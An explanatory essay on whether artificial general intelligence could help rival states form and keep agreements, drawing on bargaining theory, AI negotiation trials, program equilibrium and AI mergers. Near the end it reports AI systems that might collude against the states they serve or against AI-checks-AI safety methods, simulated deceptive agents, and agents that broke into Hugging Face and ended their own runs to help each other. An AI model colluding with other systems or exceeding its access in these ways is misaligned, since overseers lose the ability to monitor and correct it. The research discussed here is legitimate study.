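# Long-term agreements after artificial general intelligence: why AI might make them easier to form and keep

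## Why powerful groups fail to reach or keep agreements

Some writers on AI safety and the long-term future expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to make it much easier for rival groups to reach agreements and keep them for very long periods. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The groups are mostly states, but these writers also discuss companies and AI systems.

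In *trade or merge?*, a July 2008 mailing list post, Dai (2008) pointed out that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade, which means paying for bargaining and enforcement, or merge, which means losing money when managers pursue their own interests. Two AI systems might merge without that loss by building a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) suggested, as a speculation, that nations with deep disagreements could jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise and then arm those systems to enforce it. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers whether to make such deals early, before anyone knows who will end up powerful. It finds a fairly good case for allowing some of them, with guardrails.

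The expectation is far from a consensus. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi calls it "somewhat common" among futurist writers and finds the arguments for it unconvincing so far. Judging it requires knowing what stops powerful groups from agreeing now, and political scientists have a fairly exact theory of that.

### The puzzle of costly war

War is the standard example of failed bargaining because it is so destructive. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever fight, since both sides would have done better to agree on the war's outcome beforehand and avoid the destruction.

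Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 10. A war would cost each side 1, and both know that A has a 90% chance of winning. The expected value of war is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 for A and 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 for B. Any split that gives A more than 8 but less than 10 is better for both than war. A 9-to-1 split, for example, leaves each side better off by 1, the cost of fighting.

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that every party prefers to fighting. If A wins with probability *p*, and the two sides' costs as shares of the prize are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, then the range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the combined cost of the war. A settlement that both sides prefer to war may still be unfair or harsh to B, whose share can be at most 1 − *p* + *c*<sub>A</sub>.

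The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the prize is divisible. Some prizes look indivisible. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was about which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon accepts that such a case could in principle explain a war, but thinks side payments or trades on other issues can usually create a middle ground. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that the two sides could allocate even a throne by lottery, with each side's odds matching its chance of winning the war, and both would avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser of the lottery would still have an army and could use it to contest the result.

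Fearon's theory also deliberately leaves out two things that he regards as real causes of war. Leaders can be irrational, or they can enjoy the gains of a war while their subjects suffer the losses. Fearon asks why wars would still happen without these causes, and his answer is that states keep secrets and make promises that the other side can't believe.

### Secrets, and reasons to lie about them

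Parties can fail to agree even when a bargaining range exists, if they cannot find it. Suppose A still puts its own chance of winning at 90%, while B, which has a weapon A doesn't know about, puts its own chance at 50%. A will accept no less than 8 and B no less than 4, which adds up to 12 when there is only 10 to divide.

Two rational parties can't clear this up just by sharing what they know, because each can gain by lying. If B can claim to be strong without risk or sacrifice, a weak B will make the claim as readily as a strong one, so A learns nothing from it. In Fearon's model of such announcements, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war doesn't change.

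Fearon recounts that on 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Japan had a different problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe mere assertions about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining the war plan convincingly would have spoiled it.

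A party can make its claims more believable by accepting a loss or risk to back them up. For example, it can mobilise troops, which a bluffer might not dare to do. But mobilising works as a signal largely because it raises the danger of war, which the parties are trying to avoid.

Fearon acknowledges one gap in how well this explains the history of war. If secret military strength were often decisive in causing wars, leaders in a crisis should sometimes infer from an opponent's firmness that their own chances of winning are worse than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear example, although leaders frequently revise their views of an opponent's *willingness* to fight.

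Powell also has a broader objection to explaining wars by the secrets each side keeps. Each side should learn what the other can do as a war goes on, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. And in 1939 Britain moved towards war as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it learned that he was an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. This objection seems right, and it limits what one can expect from AI that only makes the parties better informed.

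### Promises that nobody can believe

The second obstacle can cause a war even between parties who have no secrets. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. Yet neither can believably promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again does not help, because repeated dealings support cooperation when a cheated party can retaliate, and a gunslinger who has been shot dead cannot.

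A commitment problem arises when a party cannot make its promise believable because it will later gain by breaking it. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect the party to carry out its promise or threat.

The problem gets worse when the balance of power changes over time. Suppose the prize is still 10 and the costs are still 1, but A's chance of winning is 50% this year and 90% next year. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If B waits, A will be able to get 8 by fighting, so B can hope for at most 2 from any settlement. A would be willing to promise B a lasting share of 4.5, since that leaves A with 5.5 and a war this year is worth only 4 to A. But B attacks now because it foresees that next year A will have every reason to reopen the deal and nobody will be able to stop it.

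A usually cannot just hand over 4.5 today, because the prizes in such disputes are seldom lump sums. Powell treats them as a flow of benefits, such as the revenue from a territory, which the parties divide anew in each period. The 10 in the example is the value of the whole flow. A can give away all of this year's income, but that is a small part of the total, and A can only promise the rest.

Powell generalizes from this example. Leaving aside the discounting of future benefits, bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the change from one period to the next is larger than the amount peace would save. In the example, the value of war to A rises by 4, from 4 to 8, while fighting now would waste only 2. If A's chance of winning had risen only to 65%, war next year would be worth 5.5 to A, and a settlement could give B as much as 4.5. That is more than B can get by fighting,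 so peace could hold.

This problem arises in real disputes. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would never press too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon judges such a promise "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". A declining state in this position may fear the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack.

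Sometimes the concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it expected him to use the advantage to demand more. The Winter War followed. Powell shows that the same mechanism drives wars over such concessions, preventive wars, and wars in which striking first brings a large advantage.

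If AGI made promises credible, it would remove a cause of war that better information does not address. But *AGI and Lock-in* also points out that AGI could speed up technological progress and social change, and with them shifts in power between states. In Powell's model, bargains break down when such shifts are large and fast.

### No court above the great powers

Companies regularly face commitment problems but mostly overcome them because they operate within states. When one firm breaks a contract, the other can go to court, and officials can seize the offender's assets. The state acts as an enforcer, a body able to detect and punish breaches of an agreement. Because both firms know this when they sign, they can believe many promises they otherwise couldn't.

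Rival great powers have no outside enforcer that can compel them to keep an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it judges to be seeking weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it cannot send an army. Assadi notes that global institutions generally have to rely on things like aid and access to markets. An enforcer that could compel the United States or China would need more hard power (the capacity to compel others by force) than either of them, and both would have to trust it not to turn that power against them. The proposed treaty AI is meant to be such an enforcer, with the task and the power of enforcing an agreement between its makers.

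Assadi cites a proposal that countries signing an environmental treaty should first place large sums in escrow, which they would forfeit if they cheated, and suggests that peace treaties could work similarly. This might be enough when the stakes are moderate, but it would hardly restrain a state that expected cheating to give it control of everything, including whoever holds the deposit.

The lack of an enforcer also underlies the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave another less safe. A country builds missiles to deter attack, its neighbour sees them and builds more, and both end up poorer and no safer. If states could bind themselves to use their weapons only in defence, the missiles would alarm nobody. Fearon argues that the security dilemma explains suspicion and arms races but does not explain war on its own, although people often use it that way.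 In his view, one must still show why the two frightened states cannot find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. If there is a reason, it will again be that they hide information from each other or cannot commit to keeping their promises.

### Competition that nobody chose

Besides leading to wars, failed agreements can let competition push the whole world into a state that almost nobody wanted, which Guive Assadi calls an "evolutionary future". His historical model is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years farming took over nearly the whole world, though probably few people would have chosen that outcome. The evidence for their preferences is thin. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose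 Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi concedes that no memoirs survive from the period and offers the story as a plausible big picture.

Assadi names three conditions under which competition might stop shaping the future. One is a world government, which could use its monopoly of force to ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people do not want. It might form by consent, or by conquest if one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar jump from China's or America's current share could leave one country with nearly all of it.

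Many parties could also coordinate strongly, sometimes without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited their licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and policed the scheme themselves. The last condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore its competitors and survive. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life until farmers had ships that could reach them.

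If none of the three conditions holds, Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future. As a rough estimate, if each condition has a 50% chance of failing given that the ones before it have failed, all three fail with a probability of one in eight. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least one in eight, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover.

Agreements could supply two of these conditions, since states might coordinate by treaty or consent to a common government. A world government would probably be what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy. Founding one could be a lock-in event, which makes some important feature of the long-term future far less uncertain. An agreement strong enough to end unwanted competition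 might therefore also be strong enough to make its terms permanent. Assadi grants that anyone confident of near-perfect coordination between AGI systems could reasonably think an evolutionary future very unlikely. He is not confident of this, partly because future technology may favour deception over transparency.

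## The case that AI will make agreements cheaper to reach

The examples so far assume that bargaining costs nothing. That is nearly true when two great powers are deciding whether to fight, since diplomacy costs far less than war, but bargaining becomes expensive when an agreement needs thousands of parties or covers hundreds of issues. Coordination costs, which economists usually call transaction costs, are what parties spend on finding, negotiating, checking and enforcing an agreement. Several economists and AI researchers expect AI to cut these costs drastically, and their argument starts from the work of the economist Ronald Coase.

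### Coase's argument

Coase argued in 1960 that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will trade until they reach an efficient outcome, whoever held the rights at the start. An outcome is efficient in this sense when no other arrangement would produce a larger total gain.

Suppose a factory gains 12,000 by polluting, and each of 1,000 nearby residents loses 20. The residents lose 20,000 in total, so stopping the pollution would produce a net gain of 8,000. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least 20,000 for permission to pollute, which is more than it would gain, so it won't. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents can pay it to stop. If each pays 16, the factory receives 16,000 and is 4,000 better off, and each resident is 4 better off. The air ends up clean either way, but in the second case the residents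 pay for it.

Now suppose that bargaining costs each resident 10 in time and legal fees. The total of 10,000 is more than the deal is worth, so the factory keeps polluting. If AI cuts the cost to 1 each, the total falls to 1,000 and the parties have 7,000 left to share. Bargaining costs make no difference here if the residents start with the right to clean air, because then nobody needs a deal. So the law largely determines how much pollution there will be when bargaining is expensive, but mainly who pays once it is cheap.

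Even at a cost of 1, the deal might fail. Every resident breathes the same air, so each would like the other 999 to pay. Coase acknowledged that private bargaining breaks down when there are many parties, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out. That paper models firms that reduce demand for one another's products when they automate jobs. The firms would do better if they all automated less, but each gains by automating no matter what the others do, so an agreement would fall apart "even with costless negotiation".

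### What an AI delegate would do

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a book chapter, applies Coase's ideas to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own for a person or organisation (the principal). Learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance are expensive largely because they take human labour, and agents could do all four at very low cost. The chapter leaves open whether people would be better off overall. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, is more confident and writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

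An agent's first job is to find out what its principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy with a house seller, who mostly cares about price and speed. It is harder with a buyer, who may care about schools, commuting time, light and many other things without being able to list them. An agent could infer some of this from behaviour, for example by noticing that the buyer keeps choosing houses near parks. However, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that preferences inferred from choices mix lasting values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts work before relationships looks the same whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. A delegate for a whole country would have this problem with many people at once, and would also need to know whose wishes count.

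The agent then searches for partners and for packages of terms. Human negotiators want to finish because their time is scarce, while an agent is limited mainly by computing power. It could hold many negotiations at once and start them very early. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents negotiating in January 2026 over rentals for summer 2027. A wider search also finds more trades across issues, in which each side gives way on what it cares about less. People can easily miss these trades, because even twenty yes-or-no issues allow more than a million packages.

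Finding such trades requires knowing what both sides want, but a party that reveals what it wants can end up with worse terms. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain on a person's behalf, includes this risk by having the other side change its concessions when an agent discloses that person's limits or weaknesses. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could ask and answer questions under rules fixed in advance. For example, a job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because the employer can learn something from the question. If every applicant's agent asks every legally permitted question and passes only the relevant answers on to the applicant, the employer learns nothing from the questions.

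Agents could also draft the terms and monitor whether the parties keep to them. In Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, an AI arbitrator reads a draft contract, flags terms that are unclear or unenforceable, and later settles disputes by releasing money from escrow. Either party can pay for a human review of the decision. Some deals that are now too risky would be worth signing if arbitration were cheap. In another sketch, an AI auditor reads one side's confidential records, reports to both sides on questions they agreed on beforehand, and then deletes the data.

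Forethought ranks six such technologies roughly by how achievable they are with present systems. The first is a facilitator that interviews up to 300 people separately, maps where they disagree, and revises a proposal until it has broad support. The second is automated negotiation, in which delegates talk through a neutral mediator that proposes deals using each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. The confidential auditor comes last because it would need to be very reliable. Forethought also thinks that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiation would require, and expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses. Treaties between great powers would therefore probably be late to benefit.

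### Krier's proposal

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay by Krier, describes how a society might run on such bargains. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In the essay, everyone has an agent that has detailed information about their wishes and bargains with millions of other agents. For instance, a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the truck's agent calculates whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price and clear the road.

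Large groups could organise in the same way. Ten thousand residents could form a coalition almost instantly and set a price for accepting a factory's emissions, which is the example above with bargaining costs close to zero. A developer who wanted to build something ugly would have to find a price that every homeowner accepts, instead of lobbying the planning authority. Krier would settle some matters, such as neighbourhood character, by equal votes rather than money. That is hard to reconcile with the developer example, where money settles such a matter.

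Krier would keep the state. Courts would still enforce the contracts, and governments would still forbid acts that should not be allowed at any price, such as releasing a pathogen. Krier expects people to start by using agents for thermostats and household chores, and to trust them with more as the agents prove useful, "perhaps one day" including disputes between states. Krier explains little about how that last step would work.

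### Trials with AI negotiators, traders and mediators

Companies already use AI agents for some bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) mentions that Walmart has used them to negotiate minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. This fits Coase's argument, since agents can bargain with suppliers whose contracts are too small to justify a human negotiator's time.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a more informal trial, a week-long market that the AI company set up among 69 of its employees in December 2025. The company's AI model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with $100 each then posted listings and haggled in ordinary language, without checking back with anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants generally rated the deals as fair, and 46%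 said in a survey afterwards that they would pay for such a service. One agent guessed its principal's taste well but made a useless purchase, because it bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

Liang and Xu studied a harder problem, in which a buyer who knows how strong demand will be negotiates quantity and payment with a seller who doesn't. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 of these negotiations against one another. They agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay. But the models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers, and this delay used up 21% to 34% of the possible gains when Liang and Xu put a price on waiting. They regard that price as a stress test rather than an estimate, and a few extra rounds between machines might cost a real company almost nothing.

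More seriously, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for middling models and zero for the strongest, so progress in AI may already be fixing this. The agents had an easier task than a real delegate in one respect. Liang and Xu gave them the exact formulas for their payoffs, so they did not have to work out what anybody wanted.

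Agents seem to have more trouble with lopsided deals. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that AI agents that negotiate and carry out their own contracts performed poorly in asymmetric settings. This is a significant weakness if it persists, because many important agreements are between parties with very different resources and needs.

People may also refuse to let AI bargain for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI adviser, one with a coach that commented on their plans, and one with a delegate that could act for them. Groups with delegates did best, capturing about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains than groups without AI had in an earlier experiment, although the difference was not statistically significant after a correction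 for multiple comparisons. Yet 44% of participants preferred the adviser and only 19% the delegate. People with an adviser often changed or ignored its proposals and went back to cautious trades. Time pressure may have contributed, since the model took about 10 of the 60 seconds allowed for each proposal.

Mediation might suit AI better, because the parties keep the final say. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) staged a quarrel over a basketball jersey. An AI always played the buyer and 164 people played the seller, with an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator, or none. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that they also helped the parties find larger joint gains was only marginal. The mediators could see both sides' priorities from the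 start, which the parties to a real dispute might well hide. The sellers' own rankings of their priorities were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.58 between those they gave before and after the quarrel.

These trials make it plausible that agents can bargain cheaply over small things, but they provide little evidence about parties with much to gain from deceiving each other.

### Hold-outs and bluffing

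If a deal needs everyone's consent, one person can hold out for an excessive payment. Krier's solution for the homeowners is a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that owners then do best by entering their true minimum, because everyone receives the same price and an inflated figure only risks losing the deal. That can't be right for every owner. If all must agree to the same price, it has to be at least the highest minimum entered, and the owner who enters that minimum may gain by asking for a little more.

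Krier adds a second safeguard, a tax on whatever value people claim. An owner who says a house is worth $10 million to block a development would have to pay tax on that amount. This looks more promising, but it needs a government to collect the tax, and nobody can tax a great power for exaggerating its demands.

Even two parties can miss a worthwhile deal when each gains by bluffing, as rival states do in Fearon's theory. Economists have proved that, under broad conditions, no voluntary bargaining system can make honesty each party's best strategy and still secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Forethought accepts that this limits its neutral mediator, but replies that designers can aim for systems in which lying rarely helps the liar, helps only a little, or helps only in cases that are hard to identify. This could work well for everyday deals, but a highly capable delegate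 might be good at identifying those cases, and a state negotiating a once-in-a-century treaty would have a strong reason to look for them.

Making communication easier can even destroy information. Employers used to learn something from a carefully tailored application because it took effort to write. Once AI can write one for every vacancy, employers receive far more applications and have more trouble choosing among them. Shahidi and colleagues discuss this case, and a reader raised it in a comment on Krier's essay, published by the Cosmos Institute. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for posts or verifying identities, which would make communication somewhat harder again. Fearon's account of crises has a similar logic, since a rival learns nothing from a threat made without risk or sacrifice.

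### Who gains from cheaper bargaining

Better delegates may take more of the gains. Anthropic secretly ran three extra copies of its employee market, and in two of them people had an even chance of getting either the company's strongest model at the time or its smallest. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. It sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while the smaller model got $38 from the same buyer. People hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 participants who had each model once, 11 preferred their results from the smaller one.

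Liang and Xu, however, found that a more capable model didn't always get a larger share. Within one company's range it tended to, but Alibaba's strong flagship model was the weakest seller against other companies' models. The agents' instructions about how patient to be had the largest effect on how they split the gains. A principal could therefore get a worse deal by choosing poor settings as well as by using a weaker model.

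Krier replies that the cost of agents will fall towards zero, and that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Governments could also give poorer people vouchers for agents, much as they pay for public defenders. The comparison with phones seems weak, because a negotiator's success depends partly on the opposing negotiator, while your phone works just as well if someone else has a better one. Shahidi and colleagues note that if an agent bargains better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes, though they expect the advantage to level off eventually.

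Easier bargaining also helps people whose agreements harm everyone else. Forethought lists companies that fix prices, criminal rings and small groups plotting a coup, and warns that confidential tools are especially easy to abuse in this way. It still favours developing some of the technology, partly because the rest of society could use it to coordinate against these groups, and because AI companies may need it to agree on a cautious pace. It also thinks that somebody will almost inevitably build these tools, so careful people should be involved early. That is a good reason to shape the technology, but it does not show that the technology will make the world better. Forethought considers some versions fairly safe, such as transparent facilitation, but rival states would probably have most use for confidential negotiation and monitoring, which conspirators would also want.

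Finally, Coase's argument takes the starting distribution of rights as given. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights to a rich factory for little money because the farmer needs cash, and that the first allocation of rights is therefore a constitutional choice. Krier would start from existing law and let democratic politics revise it, with AI agents helping citizens deliberate. Great powers have no shared legislature that could revise their starting positions, and what each can demand depends heavily on what it could take by force. If AI made bargaining between them easier, the terms would therefore reflect their unequal power.

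Krier also concedes that rulers cannot credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because nobody can enforce a contract against them. Krier answers that public prices and automated audits would make theft and bribery more politically damaging. That might restrain a government that has to face voters and courts, but it would do little to hold a rival great power to a treaty, however easy the treaty was to negotiate.

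## The case that AI systems can bind themselves to a promise

Making negotiation easier doesn't solve the commitment problem. People have few ways to solve it, partly because nobody can verify what another person will do next year. Software might offer more ways. Two programs could read each other's code before they act, or two AI systems could replace themselves with a single successor. A state could also build a machine that carries out a promise or a threat even if the state later changes its mind.

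### Programs that read each other

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet once will both defect and get 1 each. Fearon's two gunslingers are in much the same position.

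In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who submit computer programs to play on their behalf instead of choosing moves directly. Each program can read the other's text before it moves. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both players get 3. If one player switches to a different program, the texts no longer match, the opponent's program defects, and the switcher gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

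The players can trust this arrangement because they have given up the chance to change their minds. The computer runs the same program that the opponent's program has read.

Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs like these can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the payoff they could secure if the others tried to minimize it. In this game that minimum is 1, so very lopsided deals are possible. If A always cooperates and B cooperates half the time, A averages 1.5 and B averages 4. A is still better off accepting this than switching programs and getting 1. Code reading can therefore enforce unfair deals as well as fair ones, but it doesn't determine which deal the parties choose.

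Exact matching is also fragile, because two programs with the same logic would defect against each other if their programmers had named one variable differently. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Rival states that developed their AI separately would almost never produce identical code.

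Barasz and colleagues replaced matching with proof. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system is sound. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that they cooperate. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both programs cooperate". If X had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. The formal system can prove this, so it can also prove X, and both programs cooperate. This works even if they are written in different languages.

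FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, because defecting would earn 5. Their improved version, PrudentBot, defects against such programs but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

These results assume programs with unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that a program like FairBot still cooperates with itself when it can only check proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. They also considered a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. This program looks friendlier than FairBot, but surprisingly, two of them defect against each other, because Löb's theorem now applies to the statement "both programs defect". A government that gave its AI the friendlier-looking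 rule could therefore get the worse result. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since put this theory into a form that a computer can check, and solved one of the problems that Critch and colleagues left open.

A program could also run its opponent instead of proving things about it. If both programs do this, they never finish, because each simulation contains another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids the problem with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, and all the others copy it. Against this program, a player who always defects gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.2 on average. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust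 Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that this program and FairBot also cooperate with each other, so the parties don't all have to use the same method.

But the simulating program works badly with more than two players. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, a program with two opponents has to simulate both. With the 5% figure, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations would grow exponentially. A treaty among several powers would need a different design.

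### Experiments with language models

For a long time, programs were bad at understanding each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better.

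Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had AI agents write programs to play each other, using the same payoffs as above. The agents could rewrite their programs after seeing the opponent's last version and the results. Their first programs inspected the opponent's code the most, and later ones did so much less. Each pair of programs played ten rounds, so a program could do well by simply copying the opponent's last move, without reading any code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether code reading alone can sustain a promise. In a simulation where successful types of agent became more common, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of agents instructed to deceive.

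Glass used ordinary language instead of code. Each player's strategy was a short document, and a language model decided what it implied. One player, the dictator, had 60 units. After considering the other player's document, the model chose whether the dictator would share the units equally or keep them all. Of nine strategies, the most successful was to share only with those who would share with you, and the least successful was always to take everything. When two players follow the winning strategy, sharing and taking are equally consistent with it. The model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model and not to the strategies. The players could not deceive each other, because the model acted on the same document that the opponent could see.

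Duclaux and colleagues studied programs with only partial information about their opponents. In their experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation could be stable and how much emerged when successful programs spread. They worry about this result because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and these systems could collude. If rival states' AI systems could read each other well enough to keep a treaty, they might also be able to conspire against those states.

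*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. With nothing to bind them, the models gained only 7% of what full cooperation would have added. This rose to 80% when they could sign contracts with payments that depended on their actions, and to about 70% when they could hand their decisions to a mediator with a published plan. Repeated play with the same partner achieved 59%, and reputation only 23% to 32%. The models evidently make good use of binding agreements. But the experimenters enforced every contract, and rival great powers have nobody to do that for them.

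AI agents have sometimes cooperated without binding commitments. Duclaux and colleagues point to reports that some of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 ended their own runs to get information for others. But those agents shared a goal, so they are a poor guide to how AI systems working for rival states would behave.

### Merging two systems into one

Merging would go further than code reading, because the parties would stop being separate. In his July 2008 post, Dai imagines two AI systems that each have a utility function, which scores every outcome by how good it is for that system. They build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of the two functions, *w* × *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>B</sub>, and hand over all their information and assets to it. Each has to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai expects to be much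 easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running.

A merger would directly address the problem of shifting power, because A would no longer exist separately and so could not grow stronger and reopen the deal.

Bargaining power would determine the weight *w*. Suppose A and B have 100 units of resources between them, and each one's utility is the square root of the amount that goes to its own goal. A would win a war with a probability of 60%, and the winner would have 81 units left. War is worth 0.6 × √81 = 5.4 to A and 0.4 × √81 = 3.6 to B. A will therefore reject any merger that gives its goal less than about 29 units (5.4²), and B will reject any that gives its goal less than about 13 (3.6²). The merged AI would give A's goal 29 units if *w* were 0.39 and 87 units if *w* were 0.72, so both sides would accept any weight in between. If A's chance of winning were 80%, the acceptable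 weights would run from 0.51 to 0.85. The weight would thus reflect the balance of power when the merged AI was built, but the parties would still have to bargain over its exact value.

Dai suggested that any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into a singleton. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could all adopt a common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had. Dai noted that the process might stop when two blocs remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. Two rival superpowers would face much the same problem.

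Two months later, Dai (2008) described a complication in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. In the example, one AI only wants at least 60% of the reachable universe turned into paperclips, and another only wants at least 60% turned into staples. They can't both succeed, but both will fail if they split the universe evenly or fight a ruinous war. A merged AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed. If the chances were 80% for paperclips and 79% for staples, it would make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge.

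Both sides would do better with a successor that tossed a coin and pursued the winner's goal. But an agent that maximises expected utility, the usual standard of rationality, would not toss the coin. Tossing it gives an average success rate of 79.5%, which is lower than going straight for paperclips. Even if the agent tossed the coin and it came up staples, it would still prefer to make paperclips. The merged agent that both sides would accept is therefore not rational by the usual standard.

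Differences in belief can cause the same trouble. In Dai's other example, two AI systems find a locked safe and are each 90% sure of the combination, but their guesses differ. The contents are worth 3 to each of them, and trying a combination subtracts 2. If they stay separate, each expects to gain 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its guess, which is more than 2, so it tries. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and expect to gain 1.35, which is less than 2, so it would leave the safe alone. Both systems foresee this and refuse to merge.

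Dai concludes that decision theory, which was developed for individuals, needs a broader idea of rationality for AI systems that represent groups. These examples don't rule out merging, since engineers could build a successor that follows the result of the coin flip. But its makers could no longer describe it as simply maximising an agreed function, which would probably make it harder to check.

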